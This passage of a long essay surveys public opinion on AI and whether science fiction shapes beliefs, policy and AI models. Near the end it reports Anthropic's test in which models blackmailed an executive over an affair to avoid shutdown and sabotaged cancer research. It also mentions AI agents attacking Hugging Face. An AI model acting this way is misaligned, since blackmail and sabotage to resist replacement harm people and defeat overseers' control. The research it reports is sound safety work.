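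| Statement about AI in ten years | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Good or bad: public | Good or bad: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse it | +68 | +91 | −66 | −92 |
| It controls what messages people receive | +52 | +65 | −41 | −40 |
| An elite influences it | +28 | +52 | −40 | −44 |
| It controls food production | +26 | +44 | 0 | +27 |
| It determines how cities are built | +22 | +36 | +8 | +36 |
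| Humans can no longer control it | +18 | −24 | −46 | −51 |
| It makes political decisions | −17 | +4 | −50 | −29 |
| It destroys humanity | −20 | −76 | −43 | −81 |

The public rated misuse by criminals the worst of all 71 statements and more likely than almost all the others. This agrees with what people told Bode and colleagues about malice. But the public also thought it more likely than not that humans would lose control of AI within ten years, while the experts thought it unlikely. Ordinary people seem to fear both the machine and its owners.

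Members of the public rated loss of control considerably more likely than the destruction of humanity, with average answers of about 4 and 3 on the original six-point scale. These answers roughly match the situation in *Colossus*, where the machine takes charge and most people live on under it, and are more optimistic than the story of Sable.

The figures are too rough to support much more than this. Each person rated only 15 of the statements, so each average comes from about 230 members of the public or about 25 experts. Members of the public also gave answers closer to the middle of the scale, as people do when they are unsure. Their −20 for the destruction of humanity could mean that they take the possibility more seriously than experts do, or only that they don't know. They also rated AI that makes political decisions as slightly worse than AI that destroys humanity, though hardly anyone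 can really prefer extinction. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that such short statements capture quick emotional reactions more than considered judgements.

People mention AI much less often when they have to list dangers themselves. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7 per cent of Americans and 11 per cent of Dutch people included AI. An open question shows what people already have in mind, whereas a ready-made list can suggest dangers they had never considered. Because this question was only about extinction, it would still miss anyone who expects a machine to rule the survivors.

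Some of the spontaneous answers mention fiction. One Australian told Kelley and colleagues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" made them "fearful of our future robot overlords", and an American asked whether nobody watched films, since these things always end badly. Others named the *Terminator*. These answers show that stories give people a vocabulary for talking about AI, though the Australian may well have been joking.

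### The mood in 2026

Most of these surveys predate the current generation of AI systems, and some predate ChatGPT. In April 2026, King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in Britain aged 16 and over, along with separate samples of students, young people and employers. Four in ten respondents said AI had more disadvantages than advantages (Euronews, 2026). Bobby Duffy, who co-authored the survey, said the public was watching AI develop "with more fear than excitement".

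His explanation was mostly about work, especially entry-level jobs for young people. *More fear than hope* (Simperl, 2026) reports that only 28 per cent of the public thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, compared with two-thirds of employers. Thirty per cent of men and 18 per cent of women considered AI positive for humanity, and many people were undecided. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that one in five people expected AI to lead to civil unrest. Two-thirds wanted the government to regulate AI companies closely, even if that slowed development.

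In Cave and Dihal's classification, this is fear of obsolescence, a theme that novelists have used at least since *Player Piano*. It is also a fear of what other people will do with AI, and the employers who would decide whether to replace their staff were much more hopeful than the public. But the survey asked so many questions about jobs and education that the prominence of these topics in its results does not show that people had stopped worrying about machines with power. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of American and British polling, reports that people in both countries may be more concerned than optimistic, but that results differ between surveys and many people have mixed feelings.

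### Would people let a machine govern?

Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* reports a 2021 study by researchers at IE University in Spain, in which 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. So did more than 75 per cent of Chinese respondents, 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of British respondents. Differences this large make it hard to speak of one public intuition about machine rulers, and the British result shows that a European average may differ widely from opinion in a particular country.

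People who agree that AI should replace some politicians may also have very different arrangements in mind. Lechterman describes several that thinkers and programmers have proposed:

- A chatbot runs for office against human candidates, as supporters of a program called Alisa wanted it to do against Vladimir Putin in 2018.
- Every citizen trains a personal bot, and the bots negotiate laws with one another. The physicist César Hidalgo suggested this.
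- A central system works out what people want from their movements, purchases and online activity, and politicians or the system itself act on the results. The writer Jamie Susskind calls this "data democracy".
- An "algocrat" reads everything that humans have written and governs by its own judgement of what is just, whatever the public prefers.

Hidalgo's bots are meant to do what their owners want, while the algocrat would overrule people when it judged them mistaken. Only the algocrat resembles Solomon or Asimov's Machines. A Spaniard who is tired of party politics and likes the idea of a personal bot could support replacing politicians and still be horrified by *Colossus*.

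The German results seem to contradict the IE poll. Among the 71 statements, the public rated "makes political decisions" fifth from the bottom. Differences in wording may explain part of this. The IE poll asked about replacing politicians, so its respondents could compare AI with politicians, whom many people distrust. Brauner and colleagues mentioned no alternative, so their respondents could compare AI with an ideal human government or with nothing in particular. Replacing "at least some" politicians also leaves others in place to oversee the machine. However, the two studies surveyed different people in different years, and opinion may have changed.

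The voters in *Artificial Wisdom* and *Lincoln 2.0* likewise turn to a machine when they have little hope left in the alternatives. At least two patterns appear in both stories and polls. People find a machine more attractive when they compare it with politicians they dislike, and many of the same people fear losing control of it.

The German ratings may also agree with "The Evitable Conflict" in a more worrying way. On average, respondents were neutral about AI controlling food production and slightly in favour of AI determining how cities are built. In Asimov's story, nobody votes to be governed by machines, and the Machines' political power grows out of practical jobs such as managing the yeast. If the German ratings are a guide, people might accept each practical step in delegating work to AI but strongly reject the political control that results. Brauner and colleagues asked respondents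 to judge each statement separately, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone connected the food supply with political control.

The same gap limits what the survey shows about how a takeover might happen. The list includes AI that runs companies, controls people's messages, makes political decisions and escapes human control. The survey has no question about which of these would lead to another, so the ratings cannot show whether people find political office, delegation or hidden influence the most believable route to power.

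The polls also leave open whether people would give up self-government for better results, a question raised by the philosophical debate over AI rule. Some philosophers value democracy for its results, such as peace, prosperity and respect for rights. Lechterman argues that they would have to accept an AI ruler that reliably produced better results, and would even have a duty to put it in charge. Others value democracy because it treats people as equals. Lechterman thinks this objection to AI rule is weaker than it looks, because a machine would not live among its subjects as a social superior, as a king or a dictator does. A third group thinks people need a hand in making the laws they live under, and would otherwise feel like strangers even in a well-run world. Lechterman does not settle how much this interest should count, but he suspects that many people would trade it for a large reduction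 in injustice.

Sims finds the same division between Asimov, who would accept the trade, and Dick, who would not. The IE poll cannot show which side the public is on. Some who said no may have thought AI would govern badly, and they could change their minds as it improves. Others may have thought it would govern well but still wanted to be able to vote it out.

An experiment could distinguish these groups. Researchers could ask survey respondents to assume that an AI would govern better than any human politician, then tell a random half that voters could dismiss it at any election and the other half that nobody could ever remove it. The difference in support between the two halves would show how much people value being able to reverse their choice. *Vulcan's Hammer* implies that the difference would be large, though Susan Calvin would presumably expect sensible people to support the AI equally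 in both cases.

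## Whether stories change what people believe about AI

A survey respondent who answers a question about AI with "Terminator" may have learned to fear machines from the film, or may already have been uneasy and named the film as a quick way to say so. Novelists and film-makers can change public opinion if stories cause the fear, but they have much less influence if people only use stories to express a fear they already had.

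Researchers have found little sign that frightening stories change the average person's opinion of AI, though such stories may affect keen fans. Bad futures with AI seem to be much easier to describe than good ones, and stories are a likely reason. Most of the evidence is about films and robots, with hardly any about novels or machines that govern.

### Four ways a story could work

Psychologists use the term "transportation" for absorption in a story. Readers who are busy imagining a story have less attention for arguing with it. Someone hurrying through the end of *Artificial Wisdom* to learn whether Tully will expose Solomon is unlikely to stop and ask whether an AI could doctor a White House recording well enough to fool the world.

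Cultivation is a slower process that doesn't require any single programme to persuade anyone. Researchers developed the idea to explain how years of television shape people's picture of society. A person who sees a computer betray its owners in one film a year might assume after twenty years that powerful computers tend to do this, even if they have forgotten most of the films.

People also tend to form opinions from whatever comes to mind most easily. If a pollster asks them about AI in the army, they may think of a film robot with a gun well before they think of a program that schedules truck repairs, and their answer will then be about the robot.

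Finally, a story can give people a ready-made plot to fit to new events. Someone who knows *Colossus* and reads that Albania has appointed an AI minister can already picture officials trying to switch the minister off and failing. They can imagine this without believing it will happen.

These mechanisms should have different effects. Transportation should change opinions soon after a single story. Cultivation should make heavy viewers' beliefs about AI differ from everyone else's. Ease of recall should make people answer differently if they are reminded of a story just before the question. A template might change only what people can describe.

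### Reminders of frightening machines

Campaigners against autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation in a study published in 2018, which they describe in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons and about which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered the film questions first, which reminded them of fictional machines before they gave their opinions. They also tested whether using the term "killer robots" in the questions affected the answers.

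Neither the label nor the reminder made a significant difference overall. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the film questions came first. When people explained their fears in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and most gave moral or tactical reasons. Carpenter had concluded from earlier research that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever campaigners call them.

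The result for keen viewers fits ease of recall, since a reminder can bring more films to mind for someone who has seen more of them. It is weaker evidence that films caused the opposition, because Young and Carpenter controlled only who got the reminder, not who had spent years watching science fiction. The lack of a general effect does not show that films have no influence either. Most Americans had known about the Terminator for decades, so one more question about it could add little. An experiment with reminders cannot show what people would think if the film had never existed.

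*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) tested pictures as well as text. In March 2020, 1,936 American adults read a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both claims and some neither. The text came with no picture, or with images of Alexa and Siri, two friendly-looking robots, or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Marvel's Ultron). Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on it and banning it. Their answers gave a score from 0 for strong opposition to AI to 4 for strong support.

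The pictures alone made no clear difference. Average support was 2.59 after the optimistic claim and 2.41 after the frightening one, and neither differed significantly from the 2.50 average among people who read no claim. Support differed more when the claim matched the pictures. It was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read the frightening claim, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Alexa and Siri and read the optimistic one. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may have needed the words to know what the pictures implied.

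Chance could account for much of that half-point gap. With sixteen combinations and about 120 people in each, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about 0.3 points through chance alone. Chance is probably not the whole explanation, because the overall pattern was statistically significant and the extremes were the combinations one would expect. But participants answered right after reading a sentence or two, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

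### People who watch or read more

For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same people again six months later, and 1,205 responded. On average, how much science fiction people watched predicted neither their support for AI in March nor how that support had changed by the autumn. If cultivation were at work, regular viewers' attitudes should have changed differently from everyone else's.

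The average combined two opposite patterns. Among people who regularly followed technology news, estimated support was 2.89 for regular viewers of science fiction and 2.30 for people who rarely watched it. But among the regular viewers, support was 1.77 for those who often talked about technology with friends, family or colleagues, and 2.65 for those who seldom did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the news, which was mostly favourable to AI, made menacing films seem exaggerated, while in conversation people talked mostly about the menacing films because they were more fun to discuss. These explanations are plausible guesses, and the patterns are small. The combinations of viewing, news and conversation added less than one percentage point to the share of variation in later attitudes that the model explained.

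Respondents to the first survey had also said what came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction. They were no more opposed to AI than the other respondents, so associating AI with science fiction does not seem to mean that a person believes its portrayal of machines.

Science fiction may make a technology more attractive. In a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of uploading human minds to computers and making other planets habitable, although films and series have shown both going badly wrong. Respondents who said they felt immersed in science fiction were also more likely to support making other planets habitable and to expect both technologies to arrive. This fits transportation theory, but immersion had no clear link with support for mind uploading. Respondents were surveyed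 only once, so watching may have changed their views, or people who already liked such ideas may have chosen to watch.

The same problem affects one of the few findings about a novel. Felix's *Frankenscience versus the world* (2011), an article in a student newspaper, mentions a study of Michael Crichton's *Prey*, in which a swarm of nanoparticles gets out of control. People who had read the novel viewed nanotechnology more favourably than people who had not. Perhaps the novel made readers excited about nanotechnology, but it seems at least as likely that people who were already excited about it chose to read the novel.

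In two experiments, one on refugees with 1,326 people and one on religious faith with 1,316, Appel, Gabel and colleagues found that participants were more willing to read a story that agreed with their attitudes, whether it was labelled fiction or journalism. However, this preference appeared only for stories that showed refugees or faith in a good light. People with a low opinion of refugees were not especially keen on stories that showed refugees badly. If the same is true of AI, worried people may not be especially drawn to stories about machine tyranny, and self-selection would be a weaker explanation of why heavy viewers oppose autonomous weapons. But AI could easily be different, because stories about it may attract people looking for thrills, which stories about refugees seldom do.

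An experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers choose who sees what. Appel and another group of colleagues showed some participants a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others a control film. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots afterward, which is closer to gaining a template for thinking about robots than to becoming afraid of them.

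### Novels about machines in power

No experiment seems to have given people a novel about a machine taking political power and measured their beliefs afterwards. The nearest is *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018), which reports three experiments with dystopian fiction. In the first, participants read passages and watched film clips. Across the experiments, the stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence, but did not reduce their trust in politics or their sense that they could influence it. If novels about machine rulers work the same way, readers of *Colossus* might become more willing to excuse sabotage without becoming more afraid of computers.

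Opinions about machine rulers may be unusually easy to change, because few people have had a reason to form any. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes research in which AI helped participants write personal stories about distant policy risks. Compared with a standard scenario, these stories shifted attitudes to protecting satellites from cyberattack by 0.54 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about 70 per cent of the comparison group. Attitudes to science funding shifted by only 0.16 standard deviations. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and opinions on it were more closely tied to political ideology, so people had probably already made up their minds. A printed novel might have a smaller effect, because it cannot adapt to each reader.

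*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that little research has tested how even ordinary arguments change people's beliefs about catastrophic risks from AI. It reports a survey of the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Such a survey can show that people changed their answers, but not how similar people who did not attend would have answered.

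A good test of political fiction would use a short story, because many participants would never finish a novel and those who did would mostly be the ones who liked it. Researchers could commission a story about an elected machine that voters cannot remove, and randomly give participants one of four things to read:

- the story about the machine
- the same story with a human dictator in the machine's place
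- an essay that makes the same case against machine rule without a plot
- an unrelated story of similar length

Participants would say how likely they thought a machine takeover was, and whether they would accept an AI minister, before reading, straight afterwards and six months later. Comparison with the group that read about a human dictator would show whether the story had made people wary of machines or of unchecked power in general. Comparison with the group that read the essay would show whether the plot had added anything to the argument. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between Bingaman and colleagues' two claims, the researchers would need about 540 people in each group, or nearly 2,200 in all.

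They could also look for templates by having participants write a short description of life with AI before and after reading. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a similar writing task to test whether people pick up the language of what they have just read.

People may not treat a machine ruler the way their stated opinions suggest. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose experiments that simulate future technologies and measure how people behave, though they acknowledge serious doubts about the validity of such experiments. To test the effect of stories this way, researchers could have participants play a game in which an AI governs a small town, and see whether those who had read a story about a machine ruler voted sooner to dismiss the AI.

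### What students in Budapest could imagine

A survey of only people's opinions about AI would miss a story's effect on what they can imagine. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, half between October 2021 and April 2022 and half between October 2024 and February 2025, when ChatGPT was in wide use. To separate imagination from expectation, they asked the students to describe a bad and a good long-term future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked in a different part of the interview what they really expected.

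The students easily imagined bad futures. One described everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, then added that robots might operate "at a kind of dictatorship level" and oppress people. He thought this probably came from a film but did not know its title. About a third of the students shortened their answers by naming a famous work and assuming the interviewer would understand, including one who described her bad future as "Like the Matrix!"

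Most descriptions of good futures were short and vague. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. Others described robots that wash the dishes or homes that obey spoken commands, which people can more or less buy already. Some students gave detailed answers, but they rarely cited hopeful examples from science fiction and named only *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Vicsek and Pinter use the term "AI futures imagination gap" to mean that people can describe bad futures with AI vividly but good ones only in fragments. They attribute the gap to the supply of dystopian plots and the shortage of any others.

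The gap did not make the students expect disaster. Only two of the 60 considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought films exaggerate real problems. One said the films all have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified". These students expected milder versions of what the films show and typically put anything worse 100 to 200 years away. A future in which robots make daily life easier seemed more achievable to them.

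This is some evidence against the theory that people believe whatever comes to mind first. One student said she immediately thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection did not expect anything like them. However, a long interview gives people time to correct a first impression, and survey respondents may not do so.

People also seem to be poor judges of how much they rely on fiction. Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 said they liked it. Eight students said it had not influenced them, yet seven of those eight had brought it up unprompted. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Answers to a direct question are therefore hard to interpret. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023), 113 of 121 respondents said science fiction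 had influenced their views of AI at least slightly, but the researchers had recruited some of them through online forums for science-fiction fans.

In the answer that Vicsek and Pinter quote, the student who imagined a robot dictatorship goes straight from war to oppression. Nobody elects a machine or gives it a job that it later refuses to give up. He seems to have taken the ending from films he half remembered, without the politics that might lead to it. Someone who pictures a takeover this way might watch for robots in the streets and barely notice a government handing decisions to software.

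Students in the later interviews relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. A fluent chatbot made the films more believable to some, while others felt that using AI had shown them how much the films exaggerate. Different students took part in each wave, so their experience of AI may explain only part of the change. The interviews ended more than a year before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, so an estimate of 100 to 200 years might be less common now.

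Sixty students in one city cannot represent the Hungarian public, let alone the public elsewhere. Vicsek and Pinter wanted to interview non-experts, so they excluded science and engineering students and anyone working in IT, but their interviewees were still young, urban and well educated. Such people may fear AI less than others do, and they have probably seen more dystopian fiction than their grandparents. None of them mentioned Hungarian science fiction. Students in other countries who grew up on the same American films might give similar answers, but researchers would have to interview them to find out.

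The interviews cannot establish that science fiction causes the gap, either. Disaster may be easier to describe in any field, because one failure is enough for a plot, while a good society needs many things to go right at once. Researchers could test this by asking the same questions about a technology with few famous films, such as new farming methods. If people also described disaster more vividly than success in farming, films about AI would be only part of the explanation.

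### Whether dystopias mislead people

Scientists and officials have often blamed science fiction for public resistance to new technology. Kitzinger (2010) interviewed some of them, studied official documents and media reports, and argued in *Questioning the sci-fi alibi* that they use "science fiction fears" to explain away people's concerns about risk. The explanation appeals to them because it lets them treat opposition as a misunderstanding to correct. An official who blames *Frankenstein* for opposition to a genetically modified crop, for example, does not have to answer people who distrust the company that sells it.

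Kitzinger thinks audiences can tell a film from a forecast. Vicsek and Pinter cite *Science fiction fears?*, her earlier study of British focus groups with Emma Hughes, in which people discussing new technologies used fiction mainly as a metaphor or illustration. The Budapest students mostly did the same. Several pointed out that a film needs conflict to attract viewers, and a few found the films so relentlessly negative that they became more positive about AI. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect.

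The evidence so far suggests that Kitzinger is largely right about what people believe, but a sceptical viewer can still be wrong about timing. A student who thinks machine rule is two centuries away doesn't accept the film as a forecast, but has also decided that nothing needs doing yet. People are generally less willing to act on dangers that seem remote. Nearer problems, such as biased software, have no famous film to make them memorable. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film, so a dystopia could leave the public too calm.

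Whether a dystopian story misleads people also depends on how dangerous AI is. If a superintelligence would probably escape human control, someone who fears it because of *The Terminator* is right to worry, but for a bad reason. Refuting that reason without offering a better one could leave the person less prepared.

### The call for new stories

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI and other threats, found that journalists kept illustrating its work with the Terminator. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, argues in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that people "can't build positive futures" without imagining them. The institute now sponsors competitions for hopeful stories about AI.

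In one future from the Worldbuilding Competition, a centralised AI manages the fair distribution of goods, and in another, artificial governance programs advocate peace. The first is close to the world of "The Evitable Conflict", where the Machines have ended hunger and nobody can overrule them. A hopeful story of this kind could show people how to hand decisions to a machine but not how to take them back.

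Hopeful stories about AI also need conflict. The institute helped set up a television scriptwriting contest in 2022, and the winning entry is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, but its plot begins with a murder.

Vicsek and Pinter want stories that are more ambitious about how society could change, and several competing ones, because people disagree about what a good future is. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it would like and works backwards to the steps that could lead there. They warn that such exercises could end up promoting the interests of technology companies or rich countries. They cite other researchers who have asked for more realistic stories instead.

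The research on dystopias gives little reason to expect hopeful stories to change many minds. A picture of Skynet had no clear effect on people's opinion of AI, and in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, neither did a picture of a kind robot. Another difficulty may be that favourable stories appeal most to people who already agree with them, as they did in Appel, Gabel and colleagues' research.

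New stories might still give people more to say about what they want. One of the Budapest students asked for "positive utopias" because without them, he said, people keep adapting to whatever technology arrives, and "we're not developing technology for a future we want".

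## Influence on governments, companies and AI models

A story that has little effect on most of its audience could still matter a great deal if it impressed a president or the founder of an AI company. It could also change how an AI model behaves if it were included in the model's training text. The evidence about presidents and founders is mostly anecdotal, because nobody can observe what would have happened if a film such as *WarGames* (1983) had never been made. The evidence about models is better, since researchers can train the same model twice and change only the text.

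### Three politicians

In the film *WarGames*, released in June 1983, a teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into the computer that controls America's nuclear missiles and nearly starts a war. Ronald Reagan saw it at Camp David the weekend it came out, according to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory* (2016). A few days later he described the plot to officials and members of Congress and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers, which Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls the first White House policy directive on hacking.

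Kaplan says the directive resulted from the question, but the government's papers do not mention the film. A CIA official described a different origin in a note of 7 September 1983, attached to a draft called *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983). A member of the National Security Council staff had convened a small group to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August and worked from a draft by the National Security Agency. The released text of the final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), gives two reasons for the policy: the spread of new technology, and the threat from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and criminals.

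The film could still have influenced the policy, since the group met about twelve weeks after Reagan saw it. The CIA official remarked that adding computers to a policy on telecommunications changed its scope significantly, and Reagan's question about hackers could explain that addition.

Other events could also have prompted the directive. In the summer of 1983, the press reported that young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and a New York cancer hospital. A House subcommittee held hearings on computer security that autumn and published a report in April 1984, which GAO, the audit office of Congress, later cited in testimony on the directive. But the subcommittee opened its hearings with a clip from *WarGames*, so this explanation is not entirely separate from the film. The film's writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist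 who had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967. The film may have mattered mainly because it brought Ware's long-standing warning to a president who had never heard it.

If *WarGames* influenced the directive, it did so selectively. In the film, the military puts a computer in charge of launching missiles because some officers refused to fire in a drill, and the computer cannot tell a game from a war. The mistake is similar to the one in *Colossus*. The directive deals with people breaking into computers, and its released text does not discuss how much a computer should control.

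In 2023 Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain, the Entity, is an AI that has escaped its makers and can falsify almost any digital record. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if the president had not already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. That October Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

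Reed was in a position to know, but he claimed only that the film added to Biden's worries. He said that Biden had also seen fake AI images of himself and his dog, and had learned how little recorded speech it takes to clone a voice. Reed told the story while the White House was promoting the order, when a colourful anecdote was useful. The policy was well under way before the film opened in July 2023, and no clause of the order clearly depended on the film. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022 and called in the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. Later in July, it announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies.

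J. D. Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. This shows that a research scenario can reach a vice president within weeks, but not that it changed his mind. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. In the *AI 2027* ending where everyone dies, the company continues developing AI because of the same fear. The Trump administration had revoked Biden's order before the scenario came out, and its AI plan of July 2025 was mostly about building AI faster. On this evidence, Reagan's question is much more likely to have affected policy than Vance's reading of *AI 2027*.

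### Warnings and instruction manuals

These politicians at least seem to have taken the stories as warnings. Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, argues in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) that the leaders of technology companies were instead "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". She uses "the Artificial State" to mean the rule of people by machines that corporations make. According to Jennifer Szalai's review in the *New York Times*, the first half of the book traces it to a "perfectly sensible" wish for efficient government. The history resembles the delegation plot, in that officials began by counting people in a census, later gave them identification numbers, and gradually came to rely on data and prediction.

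The second half is about science fiction, especially from the 1950s and 1960s, and Asimov features prominently. Lepore thinks that technology leaders absorbed the stories' imagery but missed their warnings. The Indian Express lists some of her evidence. Google reportedly told employees to pursue ideas that sounded like science fiction, and the investor Peter Thiel has described how he invests in similar terms. Elon Musk has called *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* the book that influenced him most. Lepore reads Douglas Adams's comedy as an attack on imperialism, the very rich and unregulated capitalism. She also sees an anti-apartheid subtext in it, which she thinks Musk, who grew up in South Africa, failed to notice.

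The evidence about Musk is weaker than it looks. He says he learned from Adams's book that asking the right question is harder than answering it. That lesson is in the story, where a computer spends millions of years working out that the answer to everything is 42, and nobody knows what the question was. Musk may have understood the satire and ignored it. Szalai suggests that he might not care, and she doubts that better reading skills would save technology leaders, or anyone else, from disaster. She also finds Lepore sentimental about the democracy that the machines are replacing, since a tired worker hurrying to vote before the polls close is unlikely to be moved by the beauty of a raised hand. The Indian Express review is more admiring and complains mainly about dense prose and very long notes.

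Technology companies borrow from fiction. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 after the metaverse, a word from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash* (1992), in which people escape into a virtual world from a country that corporations have carved up. That example fits Lepore's argument. But a borrowed name or a favourite novel does not show that a company would have built something else if its founder had read different books. People who like machines tend to like science fiction, so an interest in machines could explain both a founder's reading and their career.

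Lepore's own history also weakens her argument about fiction. If the Artificial State grew out of censuses and a wish for efficiency, it might have grown without Asimov. The Indian Express reports that she sees it as the product of accident rather than design, "poorly designed and badly built". That doesn't fit well with the idea of fiction as an instruction manual, even a misread one, because people who follow a manual are trying to build what it describes.

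Some founders of AI companies understood the warnings well. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Elon Musk had been comparing AI to nuclear weapons since 2014. They helped found OpenAI at the end of 2015, partly because they did not want Google to build such a machine first. They had concluded, as few of the novelists do, that if someone was going to build a dangerous machine, it should be them. Reading more fiction would probably not have changed their minds, because they disagreed with the novelists about whether anyone can stop the other builders.

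### How a story could reach a model

AI companies train language models partly on fiction. In the first stage, called pretraining, they train a model to predict the next word or word fragment in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. In post-training, they adjust the model to answer questions, follow instructions and avoid doing harm.

A model learns to predict how a passage will continue from how similar passages usually do. In many stories, a computer resists when someone is about to switch it off. If a user tells the model that it is an AI system about to be shut down, the most likely continuation may therefore be resistance. This explanation doesn't require the model to want to survive. Researchers call the idea "self-fulfilling misalignment", because people who write about dangerous AI would be helping to produce it. But Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who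 has studied it, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

Novels and films are only one possible source, because the training text also includes news reports, forum arguments and papers in which safety researchers describe how an AI might deceive people. An experiment that removes or adds all of this together cannot isolate the effect of fiction.

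### The blackmail test

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how AI models behave when someone threatens to replace them. In one scenario the model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and models from several other companies did so in about 80 per cent or more. The scenario was fictional and Anthropic had designed it to leave the model few other options, so these figures do not measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

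*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers three possible causes of this behaviour. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded it while training Claude to be helpful and harmless, it might have spread from training on other tasks, or the safety training might have had gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on habits from pretraining. The paper concludes that these gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training had consisted of conversations with a user, while in the test the model had to act on its own with access to email.

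In a similar test, about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This supports the idea of old habits returning. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour more firmly to the character called Claude than to AI systems in general. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it.

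They then trained models on AI-written text discussing Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave. They also used AI-written stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on a large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations in which the AI sets boundaries or keeps calm. In separate comparisons, adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

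Stories may work because they can narrate a character's reasons. When the researchers trained a model on thousands of examples in which an AI simply declined to misbehave, the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, it fell to about 3 per cent. But a small set of conversations in which Claude advises users about their own moral dilemmas worked at least as well, without any stories about AI.

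Kutasov and colleagues say that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without science fiction. The success of good stories also does not prove that bad ones caused the problem, since a remedy can work without addressing the original cause.

Some of the press was less careful. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reported that the company had traced the behaviour to science fiction. It quoted Anthropic's researchers as saying that the source was internet text portraying AI as "evil and interested in self-preservation". That claim is broader than science fiction and more confident than the study. The article left out the gap in safety training, which was the study's main explanation and the part that Anthropic could most easily have prevented.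 It also described the remedy as stories about AI characters who choose differently in similar situations, although the stories were deliberately about other things.

The Next Web also reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test. This score is less reassuring for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because Anthropic trained them on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, a later model without this training. Kutasov and colleagues say that even a perfect score cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not think to test.

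### Training the same model twice

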